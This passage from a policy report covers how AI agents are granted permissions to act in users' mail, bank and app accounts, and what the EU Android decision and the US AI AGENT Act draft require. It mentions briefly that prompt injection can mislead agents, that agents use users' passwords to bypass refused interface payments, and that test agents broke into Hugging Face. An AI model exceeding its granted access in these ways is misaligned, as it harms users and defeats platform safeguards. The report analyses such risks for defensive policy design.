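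With n permissions there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows quickly. Someone whose agent has ten permissions at each of five services has 50 permissions and 1,225 pairs, and 1,000 of those pairs involve two different services. No single service sees both permissions in those 1,000 pairs, so only the agent's maker, or some program that oversees all the agent's connections, can check them.

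Information can also leak when no single agent reveals anything private, because someone can combine harmless answers from several agents. One agent might confirm that the user is away on Friday, while another gives the address for a delivery. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests two defences. Having each agent reason about what a questioner might be after reduced leaks but harmed ordinary work more than the second defence did. That defence, having agents consult each other before answering, gave a better balance between privacy and ordinary work.

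### An agent at the screen

None of these limits applies if the agent logs in with the user's password. An agent that has both a carefully limited permission and the password can log in with the password when the bank refuses a payment through the interface.

FDX notes that some major AI providers' products refuse to log in to a bank and collect transactions. But open-source tools will do it, and banks report that this traffic is rising and is harder to detect than older scraping. Developers can also limit an agent inside the browser. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that intercepts the browser's requests, matches them to actions such as making a purchase, and blocks those the user hasn't approved. This software runs on the user's side and must be able to recognise a purchase on each website.

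FDX expects access through users' passwords to stay attractive if official access is too rigid. An assistant needs different data to answer a question about budgeting than one about insurance. If each question requires a new connection, makers of assistants may go back to scraping with users' passwords. Very narrow permissions could therefore make people less safe if widening them is slow.

### Who has to enforce each limit

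| Limit | Bank or mail provider | Agent's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Payee, amount, reference, number of payments | Can refuse any payment outside them | Can check first, but the bank needn't rely on it |
| Which messages the agent may read | Can withhold the others | Can only promise not to open them |
| Expiry and revocation | Can stop further access | Has to stop its own agents and delete data |
| Passing the task on | Can check that each token only narrows | Has to issue the narrower token |
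| Where a payee or amount came from | Usually can't tell | Can track it |
| Combinations across services | Sees only its own half | Can see both halves |
| Logins with the user's password | Can try to detect them | Can refuse to make them |

The agent's maker can enforce limits, not just promise them, as long as the checks run outside the AI model. Suresh and Gao's gate works even when an email has completely misled the model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the core of the operating system gives the agent access only to the functions its task requires. Both protect against a misled agent, but not against a dishonest maker or a thief who steals the maker's tokens and uses them elsewhere. A limit enforced by the bank covers all three cases.

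An agent maker's careful rules can also fail to reach the platform. Zhou and Zhang point out that if the mail service offers only a general permission to send mail, the token can't include the user's restriction to one recipient, and the service will correctly accept the token for a message to anyone.

A law requiring platforms to offer detailed permissions would fix that loss, and would keep the limits on payees, amounts and messages in force even when the agent's maker is careless. It would do little about where a payee came from or about combinations across services, which only the maker's side can check. Those checks would have to be required of agent makers, but as FDX points out, when someone runs an assistant on their own computer, there may be no company to hold responsible if it exceeds its permission. For those agents, the platform's limits may be the only ones the law can require.

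## What do the EU's Android decision and the US AI AGENT Act bill require?

The EU's decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to 11 Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, has. Google must do this free of charge, mostly by August 2027. The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced five days later, would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let users' agents act in their accounts. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, which looks very unlikely.

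The EU's Android decision and the US AI AGENT Act bill are mainly access mandates. Neither would require a mail provider to let users limit an agent to one company's messages, or a bank to let them limit it to a single €90 payment, although the bill gives regulators some power to move in that direction.

### Where the Android decision comes from

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that puts duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. These duties apply in advance, whereas an antitrust case can take a decade to produce remedies, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let other firms' products work, free of charge, with the hardware and software features that its own services use.

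Article 6(7) doesn't specify in detail what Google must build. The European Commission can therefore open "specification proceedings", which give it six months to spell out what a gatekeeper must do. It opened them for Android in January 2026 and published draft measures in April. The final measures bind Google, but the proceedings can't end in a fine because they don't assess whether the company broke the law, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google failed to carry out the measures, the DMA would allow fines of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

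About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. The Commission was concerned that Gemini comes with many of these phones and is almost the only assistant that can act inside other apps on them.

### The 11 features

The table below follows the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), which groups the features by how a user starts an assistant, what it can see, what it can do and what computing power it gets. The last column shows where Google may require certification first.

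| Feature | What other companies' assistants will be able to do | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open from any screen and see what the user is looking at | No |
| Wake words | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to apps' data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen's contents or the phone's location to make unprompted suggestions | Yes |
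| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out named tasks in other apps, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps' screens in a separate window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Built-in AI models | Use the models already on the phone as well as Google's services can | No |
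| Assistants' own AI models | Install and run their own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

With these features, a user could hold down the home button and ask another company's assistant to pay the electricity bill. The assistant would find the bill in Gmail, one of eight Google apps that Google must open up, and pay it in the bank's app in a separate window while the user read the news.

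Oddly, the certification column shows that an assistant may need a certificate to dim the screen but not to receive live input from the microphone and camera. This may be because Android has long had permissions for the microphone and camera, which any app can ask the user to grant.

### Equal treatment of Gemini and its competitors

Google must offer the features on every Android phone, including other companies' phones, and it can't pass the work on to the manufacturers. Competitors' access must be as effective as that of Google's own services. Google may not hide access behind cumbersome settings, add extra steps for the user or reserve it for the user's default assistant. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for Gemini, it must give competitors that function at the same time.

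The rule on extra steps also affects permissions. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, a legal analysis of the April draft, reports that consent screens for other assistants could not be more burdensome than those for Google's own. If Google asked users to set a payment limit for every competing assistant but let Gemini pay without one, competitors could fairly call the extra screen an obstacle. Google could avoid the complaint by asking users to set a limit for Gemini too, but the Commission describes no duty to do so. If Gemini has a single on/off switch for acting in other apps, a single switch for its competitors would seem to satisfy the decision.

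Safeguards are hard to distinguish from nuisances under a rule against obstacles, as they are under the EU's ban on limiting payment providers to saved payees, so a cautious company will impose fewer safeguards as well as fewer nuisances.

### What the apps decide

Each app's developer decides which tasks to offer to assistants through structured integration, and the user decides whether to make them available. Google's tool for this, App Functions, lets a developer describe a task that an assistant can then request.

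This could produce very narrow permissions. A bank could offer only one task, "pay a saved payee up to €120", and an assistant using this route could request nothing else. The bank's software would enforce the limit. But the bank could also offer "make a payment" with no maximum, or offer nothing.

If a bank's app offers no tasks to AI assistants, a user's assistant can still operate it through screen automation. The assistant opens the app in a virtual window and imitates a person tapping through it, as Perplexity's Comet does on websites. The Commission's description mentions the user's consent to this but not the app developer's. In a logged-in banking app, an assistant could do whatever the customer can, unless the bank asks for a fingerprint or code before each payment. A bank that wants to control what agents do in its app therefore has a reason to offer good, narrow tasks, because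 agents may otherwise use screen automation.

### Certification for five features

For the five features marked "Yes" in the table, Google may admit only assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Google or an independent certifier will assess each assistant within four weeks of its application, and Google may not add commercial conditions. The April draft had no such programme.

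Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis of the final measures, describes how much control Google has over certifying AI assistants. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and reason well enough to act on what a user wants. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and have a process for testing its assistant against them. Google turns these broad conditions into a specific test. It also approves the outside certifiers, can withdraw certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could immediately harm users, but the measures don't specify how strong that evidence must be.

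Google can therefore test its own competitors on the features that matter most to them. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, this is hard to reconcile with a 2025 decision on how Apple's iPhones must work with other firms' devices. In that decision, the Commission held that a gatekeeper can't choose which third parties benefit from Article 6(7), and that distrust of outsiders is too subjective to justify excluding them. The most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission thinks an agent acting in someone's apps is riskier than a pair of headphones. That seems right, but the same risk would also have justified having someone other than Google run the test.

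Certification also covers the assistant rather than each task it performs, so a certified assistant could still have far more access than it needs to pay an electricity bill. Some prompt injection attacks will probably still succeed against it.

### Deadlines and objections

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft certification terms for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes final terms and starts accepting applications |
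| 1 August 2027 | Google must have implemented the features, in the Android 18 release |
| 1 August 2028 | Several assistants must be able to listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

A company that applies on the first day should have its answer by 29 May 2027, about nine weeks before the features are due. One that fails and has to fix its assistant could easily miss the launch.

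Most of the changes between April and July favoured Google. The draft set an earlier deadline of 1 January 2027 for most features. It also required regular public reports on Google's progress. Google now has to supply only the final report on each feature in publishable form, unless the Commission asks for more. The Commission held numerous technical meetings with Google and said publicly that the final measures took account of Google's comments. Wolters Kluwer's analysis attributes the later deadlines to those talks.

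Apple objected more strongly, telling the Commission that the draft would create "profound risks" for privacy, security and safety because nobody can yet predict how AI systems will behave or how people will attack them. Apple has an interest in the outcome, since Article 6(7) also binds its iPhone software, and it has challenged the 2025 decision in court. Google can also ask the EU's courts to review the Android decision. A court case doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the judges order it, so Google has to prepare for August 2027 even if it sues.

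### How narrowly an Android user could limit an assistant

Under the decision, users choose which assistants to install and which of the features each one may use. Someone could let an assistant send messages but not operate other apps' screens. That is finer control than a single switch, but it divides access by type of feature. Allowing screen automation so that an assistant can order groceries, for example, does not limit how much it may spend.

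Neither the Commission's account nor Wolters Kluwer's analysis mentions a duty to let users cap payments, name payees, restrict an assistant to one sender's mail or set an expiry date. The Commission also left the technical implementation to Google. The April draft would have required Google to create or open particular interfaces for some features, but the final measures on starting assistants and acting in apps mostly describe what other assistants must be able to do.

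This flexibility lets Google improve its design without asking the Commission, but it makes the result harder to check. Anyone can call a published interface and compare what it does with its documentation, whereas the Commission will have to test both Gemini and a competing assistant to find out whether the competitor gets results as good as Gemini's. Because Google controls the design, it also decides which permissions exist and how much each covers. Android's permissions will be uniform, like those in UK open banking, but Google, which writes them, also makes a competing assistant.

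The decision therefore mandates access. Google may still build detailed permissions, as long as they apply to Gemini too and don't make other assistants cumbersome to use.

### Which platforms the American bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) has two versions, a discussion draft that Warner published on June 29 and the bill he introduced on July 21 as S. 5051. Both are 25 pages long, and the main duties that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes in the introduced bill match those in the draft. The draft is therefore a good guide to how the bill works, though some wording may have changed.

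Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and he cited the attack. But the bill deals with agents that consumers choose to act for them, and nobody had authorised the agents that attacked Hugging Face to act for anyone there.

Under the draft, a large online platform is a product or service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. It can offer communications, shopping, social media, personal finance or AI. Gmail and Amazon would clearly qualify, and so would the most popular chatbots. An electricity company would not, so an agent could have a right to read an electricity bill in Gmail but no right to log in to the company's website.

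The draft is harder to apply to banks. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) lists online banking among the things an agent could do, but few if any American banks have more than 50 million customers for one service. It also isn't clear who would make a large bank comply, because the draft gives enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which generally has no power over banks. The draft extends the FTC's reach to telephone companies, which are normally exempt too, but not to banks. It does require the FTC to coordinate its regulations with the banking agencies, so Congress could presumably give those agencies the job of enforcement.

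### The right to appoint an agent

The AI AGENT Act bill would let every user of a covered platform appoint one or more "custodial user agents", which are software that the user expressly authorises to deal with a large platform on their behalf. The platform would have to maintain interfaces that let these agents manage the user's online interactions, purchases, content and account settings.

An agent would therefore use a separate interface from customers, which would let a platform tell the two apart. Banks currently find this difficult. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that work in the user's own browser, so the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Comet would continue under existing law.

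The draft AI AGENT Act requires an agent's provider to register with the FTC before the agent connects. Senator Mark Warner's office says registration should keep out software like "This Is Your Digital Life", a quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and gives the FTC or a recognised certification body up to 180 days to evaluate it. A dishonest provider might therefore have access for months before anyone looked closely. The certifiers must be independent of any single agent maker or platform, unlike on Android.

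Even people who run an agent only for themselves, such as with open-source software on a home computer, would have to register. They would then owe all the bill's duties to themselves. Registration would give the FTC a name for every agent, but it would do little to protect these users from their own agents' mistakes.

### What the agent would owe its user

"An AI agent that has access to a user's most sensitive data" must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026). In the draft this becomes a set of duties that no contract or consent form can remove:

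- The agent must reasonably protect the user's data and use only what the delegated service needs. Using it for advertising, profiling or sale is forbidden.
- It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care that an ordinarily prudent person would use.
- It must keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request.
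- It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent then owes the same duties.

These duties would cover some harms that no platform can check, such as an agent steering its user towards a savings account that earns the agent's maker a commission. The ban on profiling would rule out some ways of funding a free agent. The Office of Senator Mark Warner expects providers to charge users, show them advertising that isn't based on their behaviour, or perhaps earn affiliate fees that don't distort the agent's choices.

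The agent's maker must take reasonable measures to keep its agents within the duties. A "pattern or practice" of violations counts as the maker's own for penalties and loss of registration, so it is unclear what happens after one expensive mistake. When calculating a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that affected 1,000 people would count as 1,000 violations. The draft doesn't give users a right to sue.

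The draft also doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. The seller, the platform, the agent's maker and the user could each argue that someone else should pay. The draft asks a group of agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to "businesses and the Government", but not to consumers, from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes.

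### Fees and refusals

Platforms could not charge for ordinary use, but they could set reasonable thresholds for how often and how heavily agents use the interface, and charge a reasonable fee above them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner has in mind an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. An agent that looks for an electricity bill once a day should never reach a reasonable threshold.

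The US bill would require any fee to be proportional to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of providing access, and would let an agent's maker ask the FTC to review it. Risk gives a platform more discretion over fees than cost, which can be measured. For example, a platform could charge agents that make purchases more than agents that only read, much as JPMorgan wanted to charge payment firms the most for customer data.

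A platform could refuse an agent whose maker hasn't registered, whose user has withdrawn consent or which repeatedly facilitates fraud. It could also set its own privacy and security standards, as far as they are reasonably necessary to address a threat. It would have to file these with the FTC, which would publish them. Turning an agent away under those standards would involve several steps:

1. The platform sends the agent's maker its reasons and reports the refusal to the FTC.
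2. The maker gets time to meet the standards. The draft puts 14 days in brackets, which shows that the number was still open.
3. The platform can keep the agent out until the maker shows that it complies.
4. The maker can appeal, and the FTC may order access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's own information didn't support it.

In Amazon's dispute with Meta, the draft would let Amazon refuse the agent Muse for hiding its identity, but not because agents bypass the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, which doesn't threaten security or users' data. But the test favours the platform, which only needs a reason that its own evidence supports. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, so a small agent maker could run out of money before winning.

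### "Scope-limited", on the same terms as the user

The draft gives users the right to have an agent manage four broad areas of an account "on the same terms as a user". Its definition of a custodial user agent, one that acts in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", sounds like a requirement for fine-grained permissions only when read alone. Another clause prevents agents from having greater access than the user has, but doesn't specify who may set a lower limit.

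On one reading, the platform must let the user choose the scope, because an agent without limits wouldn't meet the definition. On the other, the platform need only offer full delegation, and the agent's maker supplies the limits. The second reading fits the platform's duties better, because they cover access, documentation and equal treatment but not options for narrower delegation. Gmail could then offer one switch that lets an agent do everything the user can.

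Account settings are the most dangerous of the four areas. An agent that can change them might turn on mail forwarding, replace the address for password resets, or approve wider access for itself.

Under the second reading, a user's narrower instructions would still have legal force, because an agent may not act against its user's directions. If a user set a limit of $90 and the agent paid $640, the agent's maker might have to answer to the FTC. But the platform would have carried out the payment, because it never knew about the limit. The bill would make the limit a promise that can be enforced afterwards, much like the promises in the suspended American open banking rule.

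The draft lets two agencies go further. The FTC may set the "authorized scope of delegated access" for particular commercial settings, taking account of privacy, financial security and personal safety. It could, for example, decide that shopping agents may not change passwords. That limit would apply to all users, though the FTC could perhaps also require platforms to offer users a choice.

NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols, or publish model standards where none exist, for several kinds of service. These include "scope-limited and revocable delegation credentials", which would work like narrow access tokens, as well as checking an agent's identity and registration, passing on revocations in real time and keeping records that others can audit. Together they cover most of what a permission for the electricity bill needs. But the draft doesn't require platforms to adopt what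 NIST chooses, and 180 days is short for work that NIST's existing project on agent identity has only begun. Platforms would also have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, before either NIST's standards or the FTC's rules on verifying agents were due.

The table compares what the two measures offer a user who wants to limit an agent to the electricity bill.

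| Limit | Android decision | AI AGENT Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data | By feature, and by what apps choose to share | Up to everything the user can see |
| Action | Tasks that apps offer, or the whole screen | Up to everything the user can do, unless the FTC sets a narrower scope |
| Amount and payee | No duty to offer them | The agent must obey the user, but the platform needn't check |
| Expiry and number of uses | No duty to offer them | No duty to offer them |
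| Passing the task on | Not addressed | Only with the user's specific permission |
| Revocation | The user decides which assistants may use a feature | The FTC must ensure an easy method |
| Records | Not addressed | The agent must keep them |

The American draft covers more of the list because it regulates agents as well as platforms. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, wrote in Tech Policy Press that its access provisions essentially apply portability and interoperability requirements to AI agents. She thought the conditions these provisions depend on, including agents that protect privacy and security, weren't yet in place, which was probably why Warner first published a discussion draft.

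### The bill's prospects

The U.S. Senate referred S. 5051 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the official record lists Warner as the only sponsor. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse. A member would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress under a new number, possibly with different terms.

The idea has had support from both parties before. In May 2025 Warner introduced *S. 1634* (2025) with the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, to make it easier to switch between online communications services. The AI AGENT Act's official purpose is nearly word for word the same, with "online services" in place of "online communications services". But neither Hawley nor Blumenthal joined Warner in introducing the new bill.

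Related bills have also struggled. In June 2026 the Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar revived a bill to stop large platforms from discriminating against outside services. Earlier versions had died amid strong opposition from technology companies, and industry groups opposed this one before it was officially announced, the Miami Herald reported. The AI AGENT Act would give the same companies more to object to, because it would require them to open their services to agents as well as treat competitors fairly. The registration and loyalty duties fall mainly on agent makers, so they may be easier to pass than the access duties. Without the access duties, though, platforms could keep refusing registered agents.

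### Data portability and smart data

Existing laws on moving personal data help agents to read data but seldom to act. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has let people obtain the data they gave a company in a machine-readable form and, where technically feasible, have it sent straight to another company. The company normally has a month to respond, which is too slow for an agent looking for this month's bill. The DMA goes further for gatekeepers, which must give users, and third parties that users authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to their data. Neither law gives an agent a right to send a message or make a payment. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more flexible. It lets ministers create "smart data" schemes for one industry at a time, on the model of open banking. A scheme's regulations can require companies to share a customer's data with authorised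 third parties and to let those parties act on the customer's behalf. Ministers could therefore require energy suppliers, for example, to provide access and write detailed permissions into the same regulations, but the Act doesn't oblige them to.

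## Should regulators require large platforms to offer such permissions?

Regulators have a good case for requiring large platforms that already admit AI agents to offer users narrower permissions. Requiring platforms to admit agents at all is harder to justify, because agents can harm people other than their users and the requirement might discourage platforms from building new features. The case also depends on the type of account. Payment accounts are the most similar to open banking, email accounts are fairly similar, and social network accounts are the least similar.

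Most published arguments are about whether to open platforms to agents, and narrow permissions come up mainly as a safeguard. But several of the best objections to opening platforms are also reasons to let users limit what agents can do.

### What platforms gain from keeping rival agents out

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish agents that serve the platform company that controls them from "agent advocates" that act only for the user. They expect the first successful agents to be mostly platform agents, because platform companies already have the users, data on how those users work and billions invested in AI. Such an agent could favour the company's products or those of its advertisers. Over the years it would also learn so much about its user that switching to another would be hard.

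Suppose the user's mail provider makes an agent and blocks all others from the mailbox. A user who wants an agent's help with the electricity bill then has to use the provider's, even if it recommends whichever energy supplier pays the provider a commission.

*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) gives examples of companies keeping such advantages to themselves. Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram history to personalise its own chatbot but offered other developers no interface for fetching that full profile. OpenAI didn't let developers read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even with the user's consent. When OpenAI was about to buy the coding application Windsurf, Anthropic temporarily cut off Windsurf's direct access to Anthropic's models.

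In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) compares the situation with online search. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default on Apple devices. American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo that monopoly, largely without success. Scott Morton concludes that authorities should prevent the next one. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone has no other good way to reach them.

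The best arguments against requiring these permissions are that AI has more strong competitors than search did and that opening platforms could create new gatekeepers. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) generally favours open access but warns that a dominant agent maker could gain bargaining power over the services its agents use. Someone whose agent handles their email, banking and shopping might depend on it more than on their email provider, their bank or any shop.

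Access alone may not produce competition. Narrow permissions would help by limiting a dominant agent maker, because a user who has granted separate permissions for separate tasks can give one task to a competitor's agent without changing the rest.

### Why voluntary standards may not be enough

Platforms and AI companies are already building shared standards. By August 2025, more than 5,000 servers used the Model Context Protocol. But as Moure and colleagues point out, a connector can reach only what the platform's interface exposes. Reddit, Twitter and Meta have all restricted or closed interfaces that other companies relied on.

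American banking provides strong evidence that a standard can achieve wide use and detail without a law. In 2025, about 114 million customer connections used the Financial Data Exchange's standard, which defined 660 kinds of financial data. However, joining is voluntary, and the standard does not cover starting payments.

Companies sometimes offer narrow permissions without a law, but they do so unevenly. Google offers permissions for single Drive files, but its mail permissions are much broader. Similarly, UK banks offered capped payments widely where the regulator required them and slowly where it didn't.

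### Passwords and ordinary screens

If a platform offers no suitable interface, a user can still give an agent their login. Marro and Torr argue that a good enough agent can do anything on a computer that a person can, so a platform gains little by closing its interface. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working through browsers where the user is already logged in, or through saved login cookies. Websites add new tests to detect automated visitors, and developers soon find ways around them.

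Opponents of a mandate can use the same facts to argue that if agents can already work through ordinary screens, a government has less reason to make companies build interfaces for them. Marro and Torr partly agree. They respond to the view that regulation should come first by arguing that rules arrive slowly and that agents can help people move their data in the meantime.

Platforms can block agents they recognise, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse. Blocking therefore favours agents that avoid detection, which is a bad way to decide what gets into people's accounts. The agents that get in can do anything the customer can.

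Because agents can use the same screens as people, there is less need to require platforms to give them access, but more reason to require narrow permissions. Narrow permissions alone wouldn't stop agents from using people's passwords, though, if the official route is slow or can't do the job.

### Does a right to act include a right to delegate?

Pattison and colleagues argue that someone who may pay their own electricity bill should normally be able to have an agent pay it, because the agent is only exercising the user's right. They compare the agent to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, and say that ignoring that person would mean overriding the patient.

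They propose three principles:

- Delegation: if a user is entitled to use a service, an authenticated agent acting for that user should normally be able to use it too.
- Transparency: platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, while agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. On pages that anyone can visit anonymously, an agent need only show that somebody authorised it.
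- Proportional restriction: a platform should restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, which it can show through past incidents or safety tests. The restriction must actually reduce that risk, no milder measure may work as well, and the costs must not outweigh the benefits.

A bank that refuses every agent because some might empty an account meets the first part of the proportionality test, but it fails the second part if a payment permission with a £120 cap and a fixed payee would deal with the same risk. Complete bans are therefore much harder to defend once narrow permissions exist.

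Pattison and colleagues accept several reasons for keeping agents out, including fraud, server load and other people's privacy. They also accept that some places online are for humans. In March 2026 Wikipedia banned TomWikiAssist, an agent that had been writing and editing articles. They consider the ban compatible with their principles because many such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes. They reject protecting a company's market position as a reason, and they doubt that protecting advertising revenue is a good one, since people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

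The comparison with human delegation is weaker where platforms forbid customers to lend their accounts to other people, as they often do, because they could say they are treating agents the same way. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows a subscription gets something they might have paid for, whereas an agent was never a potential customer. This reply works better for a newspaper subscription than for a shop that earns money from advertising, because the shop loses revenue when an agent skips the adverts. Agents may also cost more to serve. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that one request to an agent can produce 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. Rinehart adds that human travel agents have legal duties to their clients, and an AI agent's maker may have none.

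Pattison and colleagues want US legislators to start with disclosure rather than an immediate general right of access. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking of agents as deceptive. American competition law offers little help, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that companies generally have no duty to aid their competitors. Boulos's employer, Imbue, has a commercial interest in agents getting access.

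None of the three principles directly requires a platform to let users limit an agent's access. Pattison and colleagues expect an agent to stay within the scope its user authorised, but their principles would allow a platform to offer only full access and rely on the agent to keep to that scope.

### The delegation-rights model

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to study who should decide whether an agent may operate someone's account. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software use the holder's existing powers. The holder must be able to revoke the right and limit its scope, and the agent acts as the holder's representative without becoming the account holder.

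The model has a user, an agent maker and a platform, and works in three steps:

1. The law gives the final say over agents to the platform or to the user.
2. Each party invests in making the arrangement work. The user sets up tasks, the agent maker adapts its software to the platform, and the platform builds login and fraud checks. Nobody can recover this spending later.
3. The three bargain over the value they create. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

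Write V for the value that a group can create, after subtracting any harm. The agent maker's share is then:

[2 × V(all three) + V(user and agent) + V(agent and platform) − 2 × V(user and platform)] ÷ 6

Take some invented numbers. Together the three create £60 of value a year. The user and platform would create £36 without the agent, and the agent maker and platform £18 without this user's effort. If the platform can refuse agents, the user and agent maker create nothing without it. If the user has a right to delegate, they can still create £12, perhaps by working through a browser. Before investment costs, the shares are:

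| | Platform decides | User has the right |
|---|---|---|
| User | £20 | £22 |
| Agent maker | £11 | £13 |
| Platform | £29 | £25 |
| Total | £60 | £60 |

Suppose it costs the agent maker £12 to adapt its software. If the platform decides, the agent maker expects to get back only £11, so it doesn't build the agent, even though the agent would have added £24 of value. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which a company avoids a worthwhile investment because someone else can demand a large share of the return once the money is spent. With a right to delegate, the agent maker expects £13 and goes ahead. The user and agent maker may never need to use the browser, because having that option improves their bargaining position.

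An unconditional right doesn't deal with harm to other people, such as leaks, fraud or overloaded servers. The agent maker gets only a third of the benefit from any reduction in harm. If a safeguard costs £2 and prevents £3 of expected harm, the maker would gain only £1 from the reduction, so it leaves the safeguard out, although everyone together would be better off with it.

Zhang and Xu therefore propose "certified delegation", in which agents that meet a published risk standard get protected access and platforms may refuse all others. The standard would cover areas such as user authorisation, revocation, records, traffic limits and collecting only necessary data. In the example, certification raises the maker's share from £11 to £13. The safeguard now brings the maker £3, with £2 from protected access and £1 from reduced harm, so the maker pays for it.

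They then simulate the full model:

| Who decides | Agent maker's investment | Expected cost of harm | Value lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal outcome | 1.89 | 0.020 | None |
| Platform | 1.01 | 0.043 | 19.5% |
| User, without conditions | 1.08 | 0.041 | 17.5% |
| User, if the agent meets the standard | 1.96 | 0.020 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so the figures aren't estimates for any real platform. The figures also support parts of the argument less than they seem to. An unconditional right recovers only a little of the lost value, and it leads to slightly less expected harm than letting the platform decide. To produce a map in which platform control is often better, Zhang and Xu raised the basic level of risk and assumed that only 15% of the agent maker's investment would go to security. Platform control was then better in about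 46% of the cases they tried.

Certification does well largely because the model uses one number for both the quality and the safety of an agent, so a safety rule also forces the maker to build a more useful product. In a simulation of online shopping, $3.73 billion of the gain came from that extra usefulness and only $0.05 billion from lower risk. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also find that agent makers wouldn't choose to meet the best standard without further help, such as subsidies or lower fees.

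The model still helps show why a right might need conditions, but it includes only the agent maker's spending as a way to reduce harm. A bank that enforces a £120 cap also reduces harm, even if the agent maker has spent nothing on safety. Narrow permissions might therefore let regulators ask less of agent makers for low-risk tasks, though Zhang and Xu don't test this.

### Would platforms invest less?

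Companies might spend less on new features if they had to share them with competitors for free. The delegation-rights model can't be used to determine whether they would, because in the model the right to delegate doesn't directly reduce the platform's return on its own investment. Real platforms may lose advertising revenue or the advantage of an exclusive feature.

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a briefing for the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, points to features that companies have already withheld from Europe. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there for about six months, citing the Digital Markets Act, and later withheld others, including live translation for its AirPods. In June 2026 it also held back its new version of Siri. These delays harm European users, but they are weaker evidence about the law's effect on investment, because Apple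 benefits when the law looks burdensome.

Scott Morton expects the opposite effect on other companies. A new AI firm in Europe would know it could reach people's phones, so investors would have more reason to back it. Evidence from open banking fits this, since fintech deals rose in countries that adopted it. But Europe attracts only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, against 61% for the US, and access to Android would remove only one possible cause of that gap.

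A duty to offer narrower permissions threatens investment much less than a duty to share new features. A mail provider that already lets agents read a whole mailbox shares nothing new by letting users restrict agents to messages from one sender. It would have to pay for the engineering, though, and it could respond by closing its interface to agents. A duty to offer narrow permissions might therefore fail without some duty to provide access.

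### Two views of opening Android

Năsulea and Năsulea published their briefing on 9 April 2026, before the European Commission released its draft measures for Android on 27 April. Scott Morton wrote between the draft and the final decision in July. They disagree mainly about which danger is worse.

Scott Morton's concern is exclusion. Android reserved its best features for Gemini, and a competing assistant without them would struggle to attract users. She supports the draft's requirement that competitors' access work as well as Google's own, including in the number and design of consent screens. She argues that in earlier cases platforms technically allowed alternatives but discouraged their use through repeated permission requests and warnings.

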